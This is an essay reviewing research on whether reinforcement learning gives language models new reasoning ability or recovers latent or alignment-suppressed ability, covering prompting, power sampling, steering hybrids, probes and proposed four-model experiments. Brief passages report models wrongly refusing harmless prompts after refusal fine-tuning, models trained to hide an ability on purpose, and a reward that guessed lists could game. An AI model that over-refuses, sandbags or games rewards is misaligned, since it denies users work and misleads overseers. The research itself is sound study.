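AI systems proved several famous mathematical results in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). In October, OpenAI reported that its models had proved the 1991 local smoothing conjecture (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). These proofs show abilities well beyond those of earlier systems, but pretraining, RL, search by many agents and computing power could all have contributed. To isolate the effect of RL, a laboratory would have to test whether the base model could find the same proofs with suitable prompts and the same tools, number of agents and computing time. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison.

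## Reproducing the gains without reinforcement learning

If a better prompt or a different sampling method brings a model up to the level of its RL-trained version, the model already had the ability. Researchers have tried to match the performance of RL-trained models using prompts, sampling algorithms and small changes to a model's internal activations. Some of these methods use information from the RL-trained model they are meant to match, which makes their results weaker evidence that the original model already had the ability.

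### Prompts for recalling facts

Reasoning models often recall facts better than ordinary assistants, even though rewarding correct mathematics doesn't teach a model facts such as medical codes. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that RL improves a model's access to facts it already stores.

One of their tests consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about what medical codes mean. When DeepSeek-V3 had to give only an answer, it matched the procedure code 57.95 to a treatment for high pressure in the eye. When prompted to break the code down first, it recalled that category 57 covers bladder operations and correctly chose the replacement of a urinary catheter.

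The table shows the percentage of medical codes that several models identified correctly with three kinds of prompt, based on the majority answer from three runs.

| Model | Answer only | Answer and explanation | Walk through the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 52.6 | 59.5 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 79.4 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
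| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruct | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 led V3 by 23.7 points with the answer-only prompt and by 7.5 points with the hierarchy prompt. The hierarchy prompt didn't contain the meaning of any code, so V3 must already have stored much of the information it failed to recall with the answer-only prompt.

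The hierarchy prompt may have made the difference by getting V3 to reason before answering, rather than through the hierarchy itself. R1 reasons before answering under every prompt, but V3 did so only under this one. The explanation prompt puts the answer first, so writing the explanation can't help V3 choose. The experiment had no prompt telling V3 to reason freely, without the hierarchy, before answering.

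DeepSeek-V3.1 is a single model with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. Scores in the two modes differed by 26.8 points with the answer-only prompt and by about one point with the hierarchy prompt. A gap as large as the one between V3 and R1 can therefore appear without any difference in training.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, but their SFT, preference training and RL all differed. The comparison also leaves out the base model, so it can't show whether R1's lead comes partly from restoring abilities lost in alignment training.

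They report base-model scores for one family, Qwen2.5-32B. On medical codes, the instruct model beat the base model with all three prompts, so there is no sign that alignment training reduced access to this knowledge. But the scores may understate the base model's knowledge, because it received no worked examples and its answer-only score was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, found that the quality and length of worked examples can substantially change a base model's reasoning scores.

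Results on two other tests are unclear. On patent codes, the base, instruct and reasoning models scored 35%, 30% and 35% with the answer-only prompt. This fall and recovery would fit restoration, but on 94 questions it amounts to about five answers. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure people, places and works, the base model scored 28.1%. The paper gives the instruct model's score as 25.2% in one table and 30.2% in another, so alignment training either lowered recall by about three points or raised it by about two.

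### Reinforcement learning on unrelated facts

To separate access to existing knowledge from new knowledge, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on one set of PopQA questions and tested it on another. They searched Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text, for passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. They found no such passages for the 731 training questions and more than 100 for each of the 208 test questions. The model had failed every question in both sets three times. The sets also covered different kinds of fact. For example, the training questions covered film directors and genres, while the test questions covered composers and capital cities.

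Training with GRPO raised the test score from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same training questions raised it only to 0.96%. Neither method had shown the model the test facts, which suggests that RL made the model better at recalling facts it had learned in pretraining. The same experiment with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 7.05% for RL and 0.64% for SFT.

The starting score is 0% partly because the questions were chosen from those the model had failed three times. A model that answers a question correctly on 10% of attempts has a 73% chance of failing all three, and it might well succeed on a fourth without any training. The weaker training methods in the table below started from the same failed questions, so their results give some idea of how little this selection contributed to the gains.

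| Training method | Test questions correct, out of 208 |
|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's answers | 2 |
| SFT on the model's own correct responses, collected once | 5 |
| SFT on the model's own correct responses, collected continually | 20 |
| GRPO on responses collected once | 7 |
| GRPO on responses collected once per epoch | 16 |
| GRPO on responses collected before every update | 21 |

The comparison between GRPO and ordinary SFT exaggerates the advantage of RL. The dataset's answers are bare names, so SFT on them taught the model to answer immediately, while GRPO let it write up to 10,000 tokens. It is fairer to compare the second and third rows, which both use rejection fine-tuning. Collecting new responses as the model improved raised the result from 5 to 20. GRPO also trains the model away from wrong answers, but this added almost nothing.

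The method in the third row, rejection fine-tuning with continual sampling, is close to RL, so it hardly counts as an alternative. The result does show which part of RL mattered here.

Another weakness is that the reward counted a response as correct if it contained any accepted name, so the model could have earned reward by naming several candidates. If the final test used the same rule, some of the 21 successes may be lists of guesses. The experiment also began with an instruct model, and nobody gave the 208 questions to the Qwen3 base model, so the recovered facts could be ones that alignment training had made harder to retrieve.

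### Sampling from a sharper distribution

A prompt tells the model something about how to proceed. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoided even that by changing only how they sampled from the model. They reasoned that if RL just makes a model's likeliest answers likelier, a sampling method could do the same without training. Their method, power sampling, aims to produce each text with a probability proportional to

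p(text)^α

where p(text) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. They mostly used α = 4, which strongly favours texts that the model already finds probable.

Lowering the temperature is a more familiar way to favour probable text, but it applies the exponent to one token at a time, so the results can differ. Suppose a model begins a solution with step A 40% of the time and step B 60% of the time. A always leads to the same continuation, while B leads equally often to three different ones, so each complete B solution has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, lowering the temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, which makes B even more likely. Power sampling gives A the same weight but gives B only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely first step. Power sampling therefore favours a first step with one clear continuation over a first step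 with several.

Calculating these weights exactly would require adding up every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution too large to list. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

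min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]}

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x, and including it corrects for some rewrites being proposed more often than others. Without that correction, a rewrite 80% as probable as the current text would replace it with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block, until the whole text reaches at most 3,072 tokens. The procedure never checks whether an answer is correct.

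Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained with GRPO on MATH problems. HumanEval contains 164 programming problems. All scores are percentages for a single final answer.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
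| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and science, and beat it on programming, which the GRPO models had not trained on. It also kept the variety in responses that RL tends to remove, so it solved more MATH500 problems than the GRPO model when given many attempts at each.

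Most of the improvement on MATH500 came from the lower temperature. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature raised the score by 19.4 points, and power sampling added another 5.8. Liu and colleagues had already got 69.0% from the same model by removing its chat template. From that baseline, GRPO gained 9.5 points and power sampling reproduced about 60% of the gain, compared with 87% from the ordinary-sampling baseline. The two models have identical ordinary-sampling scores on HumanEval and on GPQA, which suggests a copying error in one model's scores.

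Memorisation may have helped power sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH500 questions word for word, and power sampling favours highly probable text, such as memorised solutions.

The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later versions are faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and reports reducing the delay more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) is up to 17.6 times as fast as the original, with equal or better accuracy on four benchmarks.

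### Harder problems

Power sampling helps much less on the AIME. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then tried to reproduce the gain by changing how the base model generated text. On the 2024 exam, the base model scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 16.7% when it always chose the most likely next token. The RL model scored 23.1%. On the 2025 exam, power sampling scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most likely token, and the RL model scored 22.9%. Results for an 8-billion-parameter model were similar.

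Answer length may explain part of the failure. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text can produce more of it. A different exponent or a higher length limit might help, but with these settings, sharpening the base model's distribution did not reproduce all of the gain from RL.

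The same team found a simpler change that did work. The RL model began its answers with "Alright", while the base model began in many different ways. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" and then continue on its own raised its average over 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%. RL had raised it to 19.3%, so one word recovered about a third of the gain. The word carries no information about any particular problem, so this is good evidence that the base model already had that part of the ability.

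Recovering most of the rest required the RL model. The program ran both models on the text so far and used the RL model's top-ranked next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened for about 4% of tokens, and the base model wrote the rest. The average score reached 18.4%, which recovered 90% of the gain. Inserting the base model's own top-ranked token at those points instead gave an average of only 14.7%, so the improvement depended on the RL model's choices and not merely on using a top-ranked token.

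Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, report an even closer match. They reproduced the RL models' scores exactly by replacing 1% to 4% of tokens. But they had each model always choose its most likely token. If two models agree on 97 tokens out of 100 and we use the RL model's choice for the other three, the result is the RL model's answer, word for word. The procedure guarantees the match, so it isn't evidence of what the base model could do.

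They also found that nearly all of the RL models' preferred tokens were among the base model's top five, usually in second place. RL had therefore changed which of several plausible continuations the model took. This can still change the model's ability substantially if a solution depends on many such choices.

Akgül and colleagues also built ReasonMaxxer, a training method that needs less compute than RL. It samples a few hundred answers from the base model, marks them right or wrong, and adjusts the model only at tokens where it was uncertain. They report that this matches or beats full RL on six mathematics benchmarks after minutes of training on one GPU. So little data could hardly teach a model much mathematics, so the result supports the view that the ability was already latent in the base model. However, ReasonMaxxer still learns from graded answers, as RL does.

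### Steering a base model with a classifier

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate a model's ability to carry out reasoning steps from its ability to use them at the right time. For each of nine pairs of base and reasoning models, they built a hybrid model in three stages.

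They first collected the reasoning model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, and averaged them over each sentence. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, which another language model gave names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".

Next, they trained one steering vector per category. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. To train the vectors, they ran the reasoning model's answers through the base model, found the tokens the base model would not have chosen, and adjusted the vectors to make those tokens more likely. They also added a small network to set the strength of each push.

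When the hybrid solves a problem, both models process the text. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If their predictions differ, the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activations to a category. The program then adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token. In hybrids based on RL models, a vector was added for about 5% to 12% of tokens.

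Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap each hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On average across three mathematics tests, hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by RL. These Open-Reasoner-Zero models came from Qwen2.5 base models without any alignment training, so restoration can't explain the result. For models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the reported figure is 11%, but the published scores for the four SFT models average 8.5%. Including QwQ-32B, which had both SFT and RL, raises the average to 11%.

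They attribute the difference to the source of the training text. RL trains a model on its own answers, so the model learns when to use steps that the base model can already carry out. SFT trains it on a stronger model's answers, which may contain steps that the base model can't carry out and that a vector therefore can't trigger.

The results for Qwen2.5-32B, which served as the base model in both kinds of pair, count against this account.

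| Reasoning model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL) | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL) | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B (SFT) | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| R1-Distill-32B (SFT) | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

This base model scored 95.5% on GSM8K with vectors from the RL pair, but only 78.4% with vectors from the SFT pair. Since it could solve the problems with the RL vectors, a lack of ability can't explain the low recovery with the SFT vectors. The SFT vectors may have been worse at making it write like a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's text. Venhoff and colleagues accept that limits in how they trained the vectors could explain the result.

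The base models also had a poor prompt. Each received a bare question followed by "A:", while the reasoning models were told to reason step by step. The researchers chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but it widened the gap that the hybrids had to close. Zeng and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B at 92.9% on GSM8K and 68.6% on MATH500. Reaching those scores with a prompt alone would recover 84% of the gap to the RL model on GSM8K, but only 22% on MATH500. The comparisons are rough because the two papers graded answers differently, but they suggest that a better prompt could replace most of the steering on easy problems and much less of it on hard ones.

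The choice of category mattered. On GSM8K and MATH500, hybrids based on two of the RL models recovered about 77% of the gap. With randomly chosen categories they recovered between 20% and 28%, and with random vectors they did worse than the base models.

The sequence of vectors could in principle encode an answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that there are too few vectors for this. Each choice among 15 categories carries almost four bits, so 60 steered tokens could carry more than 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only ten. The vectors probably did not work as such a code, since training gave each one a general function. But the classifier's choices depend on how the RL model processes the problem, and they may include judgements that the base model could not have made.

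### Error representations during training

Another approach is to examine a model's activations during RL. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, did this for 13 checkpoints from the RLVR stage of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, from step 200 to step 2,600.

They took GSM8K problems that the model had solved and planted a mistake in an early step, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to tell the corrupted solutions from the originals. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random corrupted solution above a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the mistake was adding 3, the probe scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no trend. Results for two other kinds of mistake were equally flat.

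A flat result could mean the probes were too crude to detect a change, so Bangera and Gupta also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These probes scored 0.93 at the token where the model gives its final answer but close to 0.5 in the reasoning before it. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changed the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

There was little improvement for such a change to explain. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of the 128 tested. The earliest checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of RL, so the results would not show any rapid change at the start. A probe also shows only that information is present, so its score would stay the same if a model learned to act on signs of an error that it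 had always represented.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues also looked for internal changes by comparing the activations of Qwen2.5-32B's base model with those of its later versions. The similarity between the reasoning model's activations and the base model's was 0.950 for questions about medical codes and 0.961 for statements of the answers, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers take this as a sign that later training changes how a model processes questions more than what it stores. The difference between the two scores is small, and the instruct model shows the same pattern, at 0.966 and 0.976, so the pattern isn't specific to RL.

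### What a matching score can show

Two methods can get the same score by solving different problems. If two models each solve 375 of the 500 problems in MATH500, they could differ on as many as 250. Their reasoning can also differ, as in an example from Karan and Du about finding the remainder when −11,213,141 is divided by 18. With power sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did the division and got the correct answer, 13. The GRPO model added up the digits, a shortcut that works for 9 but not for 18, and got 4. Comparing results problem by problem would better test whether power sampling and RL draw on the same ability.

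Even if these methods matched RL exactly, the source of their gains would still be in question. A fixed prompt contains no information about the particular problem, so when it raises a score, the rest must come from the model. Power sampling adds only computation, and whether its gains count as evidence of an existing ability depends on how much it adds. It uses nine times the usual number of tokens, which is modest compared with the 256 or 1,024 attempts in a pass@k test. It also selects one answer without an answer key, so where it works, it is stronger evidence of a usable latent ability than a high pass@256. It looks weaker as a replacement for RL, because an RL model given nine times the tokens could take a majority vote. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that power sampling combines badly with such votes, since less varied answers can agree on the same mistake.

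The hybrid models and the borrowed tokens are different because they use information from a model already trained with RL. A student might be able to carry out every technique of integration but not tell which one an integral needs. The student may pass an exam if a tutor names the technique each time, but choosing the technique is a large part of knowing how to integrate. Similarly, the classifier in a hybrid is part of the ability. The hybrid's success shows that the base model could carry out the steps, but not that the whole ability was latent, because the base model might not have solved the problems without the classifier.

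An experimenter could test this by choosing the categories from the base model's activations alone. Akgül and colleagues did part of this when they found that the base model's own uncertainty indicates fairly well where a correction is needed, but they still took the corrections from the RL model. If a hybrid with categories chosen without the RL model still recovered about 76% of the gap, the base model would already have contained the information needed to decide when to use each step, as well as the ability to carry it out.

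## How to tell restored ability from new ability

Prompts and sampling methods can show that a model had an ability before RL, but not whether alignment training had weakened it. To find that out, an experimenter has to vary the alignment training and keep everything else the same.

### The four-model comparison

The experimenter copies a base model and fine-tunes the copy for safety. Both models then go through the same RLVR, with the same problems, number of steps and limit on answer length. The experimenter tests all four models, two from before RLVR and two from after, at pass@1 and at pass@k for a large k. The scores below are invented.

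| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 95% |
| Aligned copy | 45% | 90% |
| Base model after RL | 85% | 94% |
| Aligned copy after RL | 80% | 94% |

With one attempt per problem, safety fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 15 points. RL then raised the aligned copy's score by 35 points and the base model's by 25. The base model's gain must come from latent or new ability, as in any zero-RL run. The aligned copy's extra 10 points are an estimate of how much ability RL restored. The aligned copy still finishes 5 points behind the base model, so RL closed 10 points of the 15-point gap.

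The estimate assumes that RL would have added 25 points to the aligned copy even with nothing to repair. It might have added more, because a model at 45% has more room to improve than one at 60%. RL might also teach the task to almost any starting model, as it seems to have done with Misra and colleagues' corrupted models, nearly all of which finished at about 60%. The aligned copy would then catch up whether or not its old ability had returned.

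The experimenter can use the same four models to test for new ability, by looking for problems that neither the base model nor the aligned copy solves in hundreds of attempts but that both RL models solve regularly. If the base model can solve a problem, the aligned copy can't, and the aligned copy can after RL, restoration is the better explanation.

All four models need equally good prompts, and these will often differ from model to model. A fair procedure is to try the same set of prompts on every model, pick the best one for each using problems that aren't in the test, and then run the test.

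Grading can also make an ability look lost when it isn't. Harmon and colleagues used a language model to judge answers because they found that some models trained on programming answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of an option's letter. Refusals also need to be counted separately, because an aligned model that refuses a test question scores lower even if it could have solved the problem. Xie and colleagues found that a reasoning model fine-tuned on just ten refusal examples wrongly refused about half of a set of harmless prompts.

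### The most that restoration can explain

Three of the four scores are enough to set a limit. Let B be the base model's score, A the aligned copy's score, and R the aligned copy's score after RL. When B and R are both higher than A,

share of the gain due to restoration ≤ min(B − A, R − A) / (R − A)

The points RL restores can't exceed the points alignment training removed (B − A) or the total gain from RL (R − A). In the example, B = 60, A = 45 and R = 80, so restoration explains at most 15 of the 35 points gained, or 43%, and the other 20 must have another explanation.

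A poor prompt can change the answer. If it lowers the base model's score to 50%, the apparent loss shrinks to 5 points and the limit falls to 14%. If it lowers the score to 45% or less, alignment training seems to have removed nothing. A poor prompt for the aligned copy has the opposite effect. If it lowers the copy's score to 35%, the copy seems to have lost 25 points and gained 45, and the limit rises to 56%.

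The result also depends on k. At pass@256, the aligned copy in the table lost 5 points in alignment training and gained 4 in reinforcement learning, so restoration could explain the entire gain. This doesn't conflict with the 43% at pass@1, because most of the gain there is greater reliability, while the small gain at pass@256 may come from problems that alignment training had made nearly impossible for the model.

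The formula also fails if alignment training stops the model from solving some problems but enables it to solve others. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning does both. Suppose the test has 100 problems and the base model solves 60. After alignment training, the model fails 25 of those 60 but solves 10 others, so it scores 45. If RL restores all 25 and adds 10 that neither earlier model solved, the score is 80 again, but restoration now accounts for 25 of the 35 points gained, or 71%. Experimenters can avoid this error by comparing the models' success rates on each problem over many attempts.

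Small losses are hard to measure. With 500 problems and one attempt at each, the difference between scores of 60% and 45% has a standard error of about 3 points if the errors are independent. This standard error is about as large as the loss in mathematics that Harmon and colleagues measured for most general-purpose Qwen models.

### Separating safety content from fine-tuning

Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so the experiment needs a control copy fine-tuned on an equal amount of harmless data. If the control falls from 60% to 50% and the safety-trained copy falls from 60% to 45%, only 5 of the 15 points lost come from the safety content.

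The harmless examples should match the safety examples in number, length and author. Xie and colleagues reduced the loss of reasoning by having the model being trained restate the safety data in its own words. If that model wrote the harmless examples and another model wrote the safety examples, the harmless ones could therefore damage reasoning less because of their style rather than their content.

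A control can have a surprisingly large effect. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers in a box. After training on boxed mathematics answers alone, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with a sentence stating the rule, it boxed 94.5%. When each began with an unrelated sentence instead, it still boxed 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Without that control, they could have credited the whole improvement to the stated rule.

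Another control is to replace the RL with more SFT on the aligned copy's own answers to harmless instructions. In de la Fuente and Conmy's work, this restored most of a lost science score. If it recovers as much as RLVR does, the repair doesn't require rewards for correct answers.

Another check is to fine-tune copies of a model on different amounts of safety data, then apply the same RL run to each. If RL restores what safety fine-tuning removed, the copies that lost more ability should gain more. How much safety data it takes to cause a loss is uncertain. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of refusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, but *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports stable reasoning with 100 to 2,000 examples of a different kind.

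In Xie and colleagues' first experiment, the model scored 16.4% after training on 600 examples without any rewriting, but in their second it scored 29.0%. If the conditions were the same, two training runs can differ by almost 13 points, so researchers need several runs for each amount of data.

The range of safety training amounts tested should include very small ones. Ten refusal examples raised the model's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for 1,000 examples. A model may therefore learn most of its refusals well before its reasoning suffers. The training method also matters. Jia and colleagues used RL for safety training and largely preserved reasoning, so a later RLVR run would have little to restore.

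### The nearest published experiments

A non-exhaustive search of work published up to December 2026 found no study that runs the full comparison with real safety fine-tuning. The study with the closest design is *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), in which Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and saved copies along the way. On each copy, they ran GRPO alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO. They prompted the base models with eight worked examples, the number that worked best, and the trained models with only the question.

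The SFT taught mathematics and raised scores on grade-school problems, so RL had no lost ability to restore there. Once pretraining had reached 10 billion tokens, GRPO alone scored as well on a single attempt as SFT followed by GRPO. But GRPO raised pass@32 when it started from the base model and slightly lowered it when it followed SFT. An experimenter who tested only GRPO after SFT would conclude that RL merely makes existing abilities more reliable. The rise from the base model is weak evidence of new ability, though, because 32 attempts can easily miss an ability the base model already had.

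Cai and colleagues also found that ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on the 2024 AIME by 3.3 points (one problem) for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it by 13.3 points (four problems) for the base version. The difference could reflect restoration, but only if the instruct model started below the base model. It could also be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 16.7 points on the same exam, so starting from an instruct model doesn't reliably produce a gain.

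*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) ran the same RL on base and instruct models, rewarding them for obeying instructions that a program can check. Qwen2.5-7B finished at 87.8% when RL started from the base model, and rose from 74.7% to 89.1% when it started from the instruct model. The researchers didn't score the base models before RL because those models had no chat template. Without that score (B), we can't tell whether instruction tuning had removed any ability.

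Comparing the assistant and zero-RL branches of the released Olmo 3 checkpoints would reveal little about the effect of alignment training, because safety varies so much between RL runs. Latif and colleagues measured the safety of five zero-RL versions of Olmo 3 with different training goals. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 10.3% for the model trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks.

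### How quickly an ability returns

If fine-tuning has only suppressed an ability, a few examples should restore it faster than they could teach it to a model that never had it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* to argue that fine-tuning usually leaves pretrained abilities intact.

Jain and colleagues trained small models to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could keep counting *a* and add one. They call this kind of small change a wrapper. When they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons from such a model, it got better at counting *a* again. With retraining, the fine-tuned models recovered the old task in 100 to 3,000 steps, whereas a model that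 had only ever learned to count *b* needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*.

The researchers repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control had seen no twists in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for the two of the six fine-tuned models that began retraining at the same level.

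| Retraining steps | Control | Fine-tuned model 1 | Fine-tuned model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 31% | 56% | 44% |
| 300 | 44% | 69% | 81% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 75% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models improved faster, but the control had caught up by step 3,000, so testing only at the end would have missed the difference. The samples also seem to have been tiny, because nearly all of the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth. If each sample had 16 stories, the gap between 31% and 44% is two stories.

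A suitable control for mathematics is hard to find, because any language model good enough to compare has probably been trained on some mathematics. Fast relearning also can't distinguish restored ability from latent ability, since a base model with a latent ability should improve after a few examples too. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to give the same examples to the base model and the aligned copy. If alignment training only suppressed the ability, the aligned copy should quickly catch up with the base model.

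Retraining can show that an ability was restored only if the training examples don't teach the test answers. Research on unlearning tries to make models forget chosen material. In that field, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on paragraphs that covered an erased subject but left out the answers to the test questions. Any answers that came back must have been in the model already. An equivalent experiment for reasoning would retrain a model on one kind of problem and test it on another.

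The sentence structure of the training examples can matter more than their topic. In one experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text about the same topic as the forgotten material restored nothing even after many steps, while training on text with similar sentence structure restored the material within a few. An experimenter who tried only text on the same topic would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

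Slow relearning doesn't prove that an ability is gone either. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing strings that used the other rules, but their ability to interpret those rules in a string lasted far longer.

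Luo and colleagues trace the difference to two kinds of movement in the parameters. Suppression comes from a steady push in one direction, so after t steps at learning rate η the parameters have moved a distance proportional to ηt. The later damage comes from random jitter, which adds up more slowly:

steady push: distance ∝ ηt, so steps needed ∝ 1/η

random jitter: distance ∝ η√t, so steps needed ∝ 1/η²

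Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make suppression ten times slower and the loss of internal features a hundred times slower. Results at three learning rates fit this pattern. Luo and colleagues saw similar behavior in a model trained on English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English, it almost stopped writing French within 100 steps, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only later. The model relearned French immediately if retraining began before this deterioration, and much more slowly if it began afterwards.

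In the grammar experiment, models that had received more fine-tuning took longer to relearn, even when their internal features were intact. The model relearned the simplest rules more slowly than a new model learned them from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. That test used a single random seed. Luo and colleagues also studied only SFT, so recovery speed under RL may differ.

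Researchers have also trained models to hide an ability on purpose, to see whether further training recovers it.

### Recovery in subjects that RL did not train

Safety fine-tuning may damage several abilities at once, while RLVR usually rewards only one or two. Suppose safety fine-tuning lowers a model's science score from 50% to 40%, and RL on mathematics then raises it to 48%. The model can't have learned those science answers from the math rewards, so the recovery suggests that RL reversed some general change, such as a habit of reasoning too briefly.

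Training on mathematics can also improve an undamaged model's science scores, which is another reason to train the base model. If the same RL raises the base model's science score from 50% to 52%, ordinary transfer accounts for about 2 of the 8 points, leaving 6 for restoration.

Most of the available evidence suggests that RL does not restore lost abilities. Bansal and colleagues tested their models on six benchmarks outside mathematics. SFT on mathematics lowered the average score, while RL applied directly to the base model left it almost unchanged. They report that every recipe built on SFT finished 5 to 8 points down, which would include SFT followed by RL, so RL on mathematics apparently did not repair the damage elsewhere. Similarly, RL barely changed the MMLU-Pro scores in Jin and colleagues' work.

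Even if the gains from RL don't transfer to other subjects, RL may still have restored lost ability in the trained subject. For example, it may restore mathematical ability through changes that don't affect performance in history or law.

### Movement back towards the base model

If RL undoes alignment training, the model's parameters might move back towards their old values. Write θ_B, θ_A and θ_R for the parameters of the base model, the aligned copy, and the aligned copy after RL. The share of the way back is

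(θ_R − θ_A)·(θ_B − θ_A) / |θ_B − θ_A|²

A value of 1 means that RL has reversed all of the earlier change, and 0 means that it has reversed none. In a two-parameter model with θ_B = (0, 0), θ_A = (3, 0) and θ_R = (1, 4), the share is 6/9, so RL has reversed two-thirds of the change. But the distance from the base model has grown from 3 to about 4.1 because RL also moved the other parameter, so an experimenter who measured only distance would miss the reversal.

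Training other than RL may also move a model's weights back towards the base model's. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased a logical rule from small networks and then trained them on unrelated rules. The weights moved almost straight back along the direction of the erasure. If language models behave the same way, a return towards the base model's weights doesn't show that rewards for correct reasoning caused the repair. Comparing the RL-trained model with the copy that receives harmless training instead would help to check this.

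Comparing a model's internal features may distinguish restored ability from new ability better than comparing its weights. But RL can restore a model's score without restoring the old features, as it did in Jin and colleagues' card game.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

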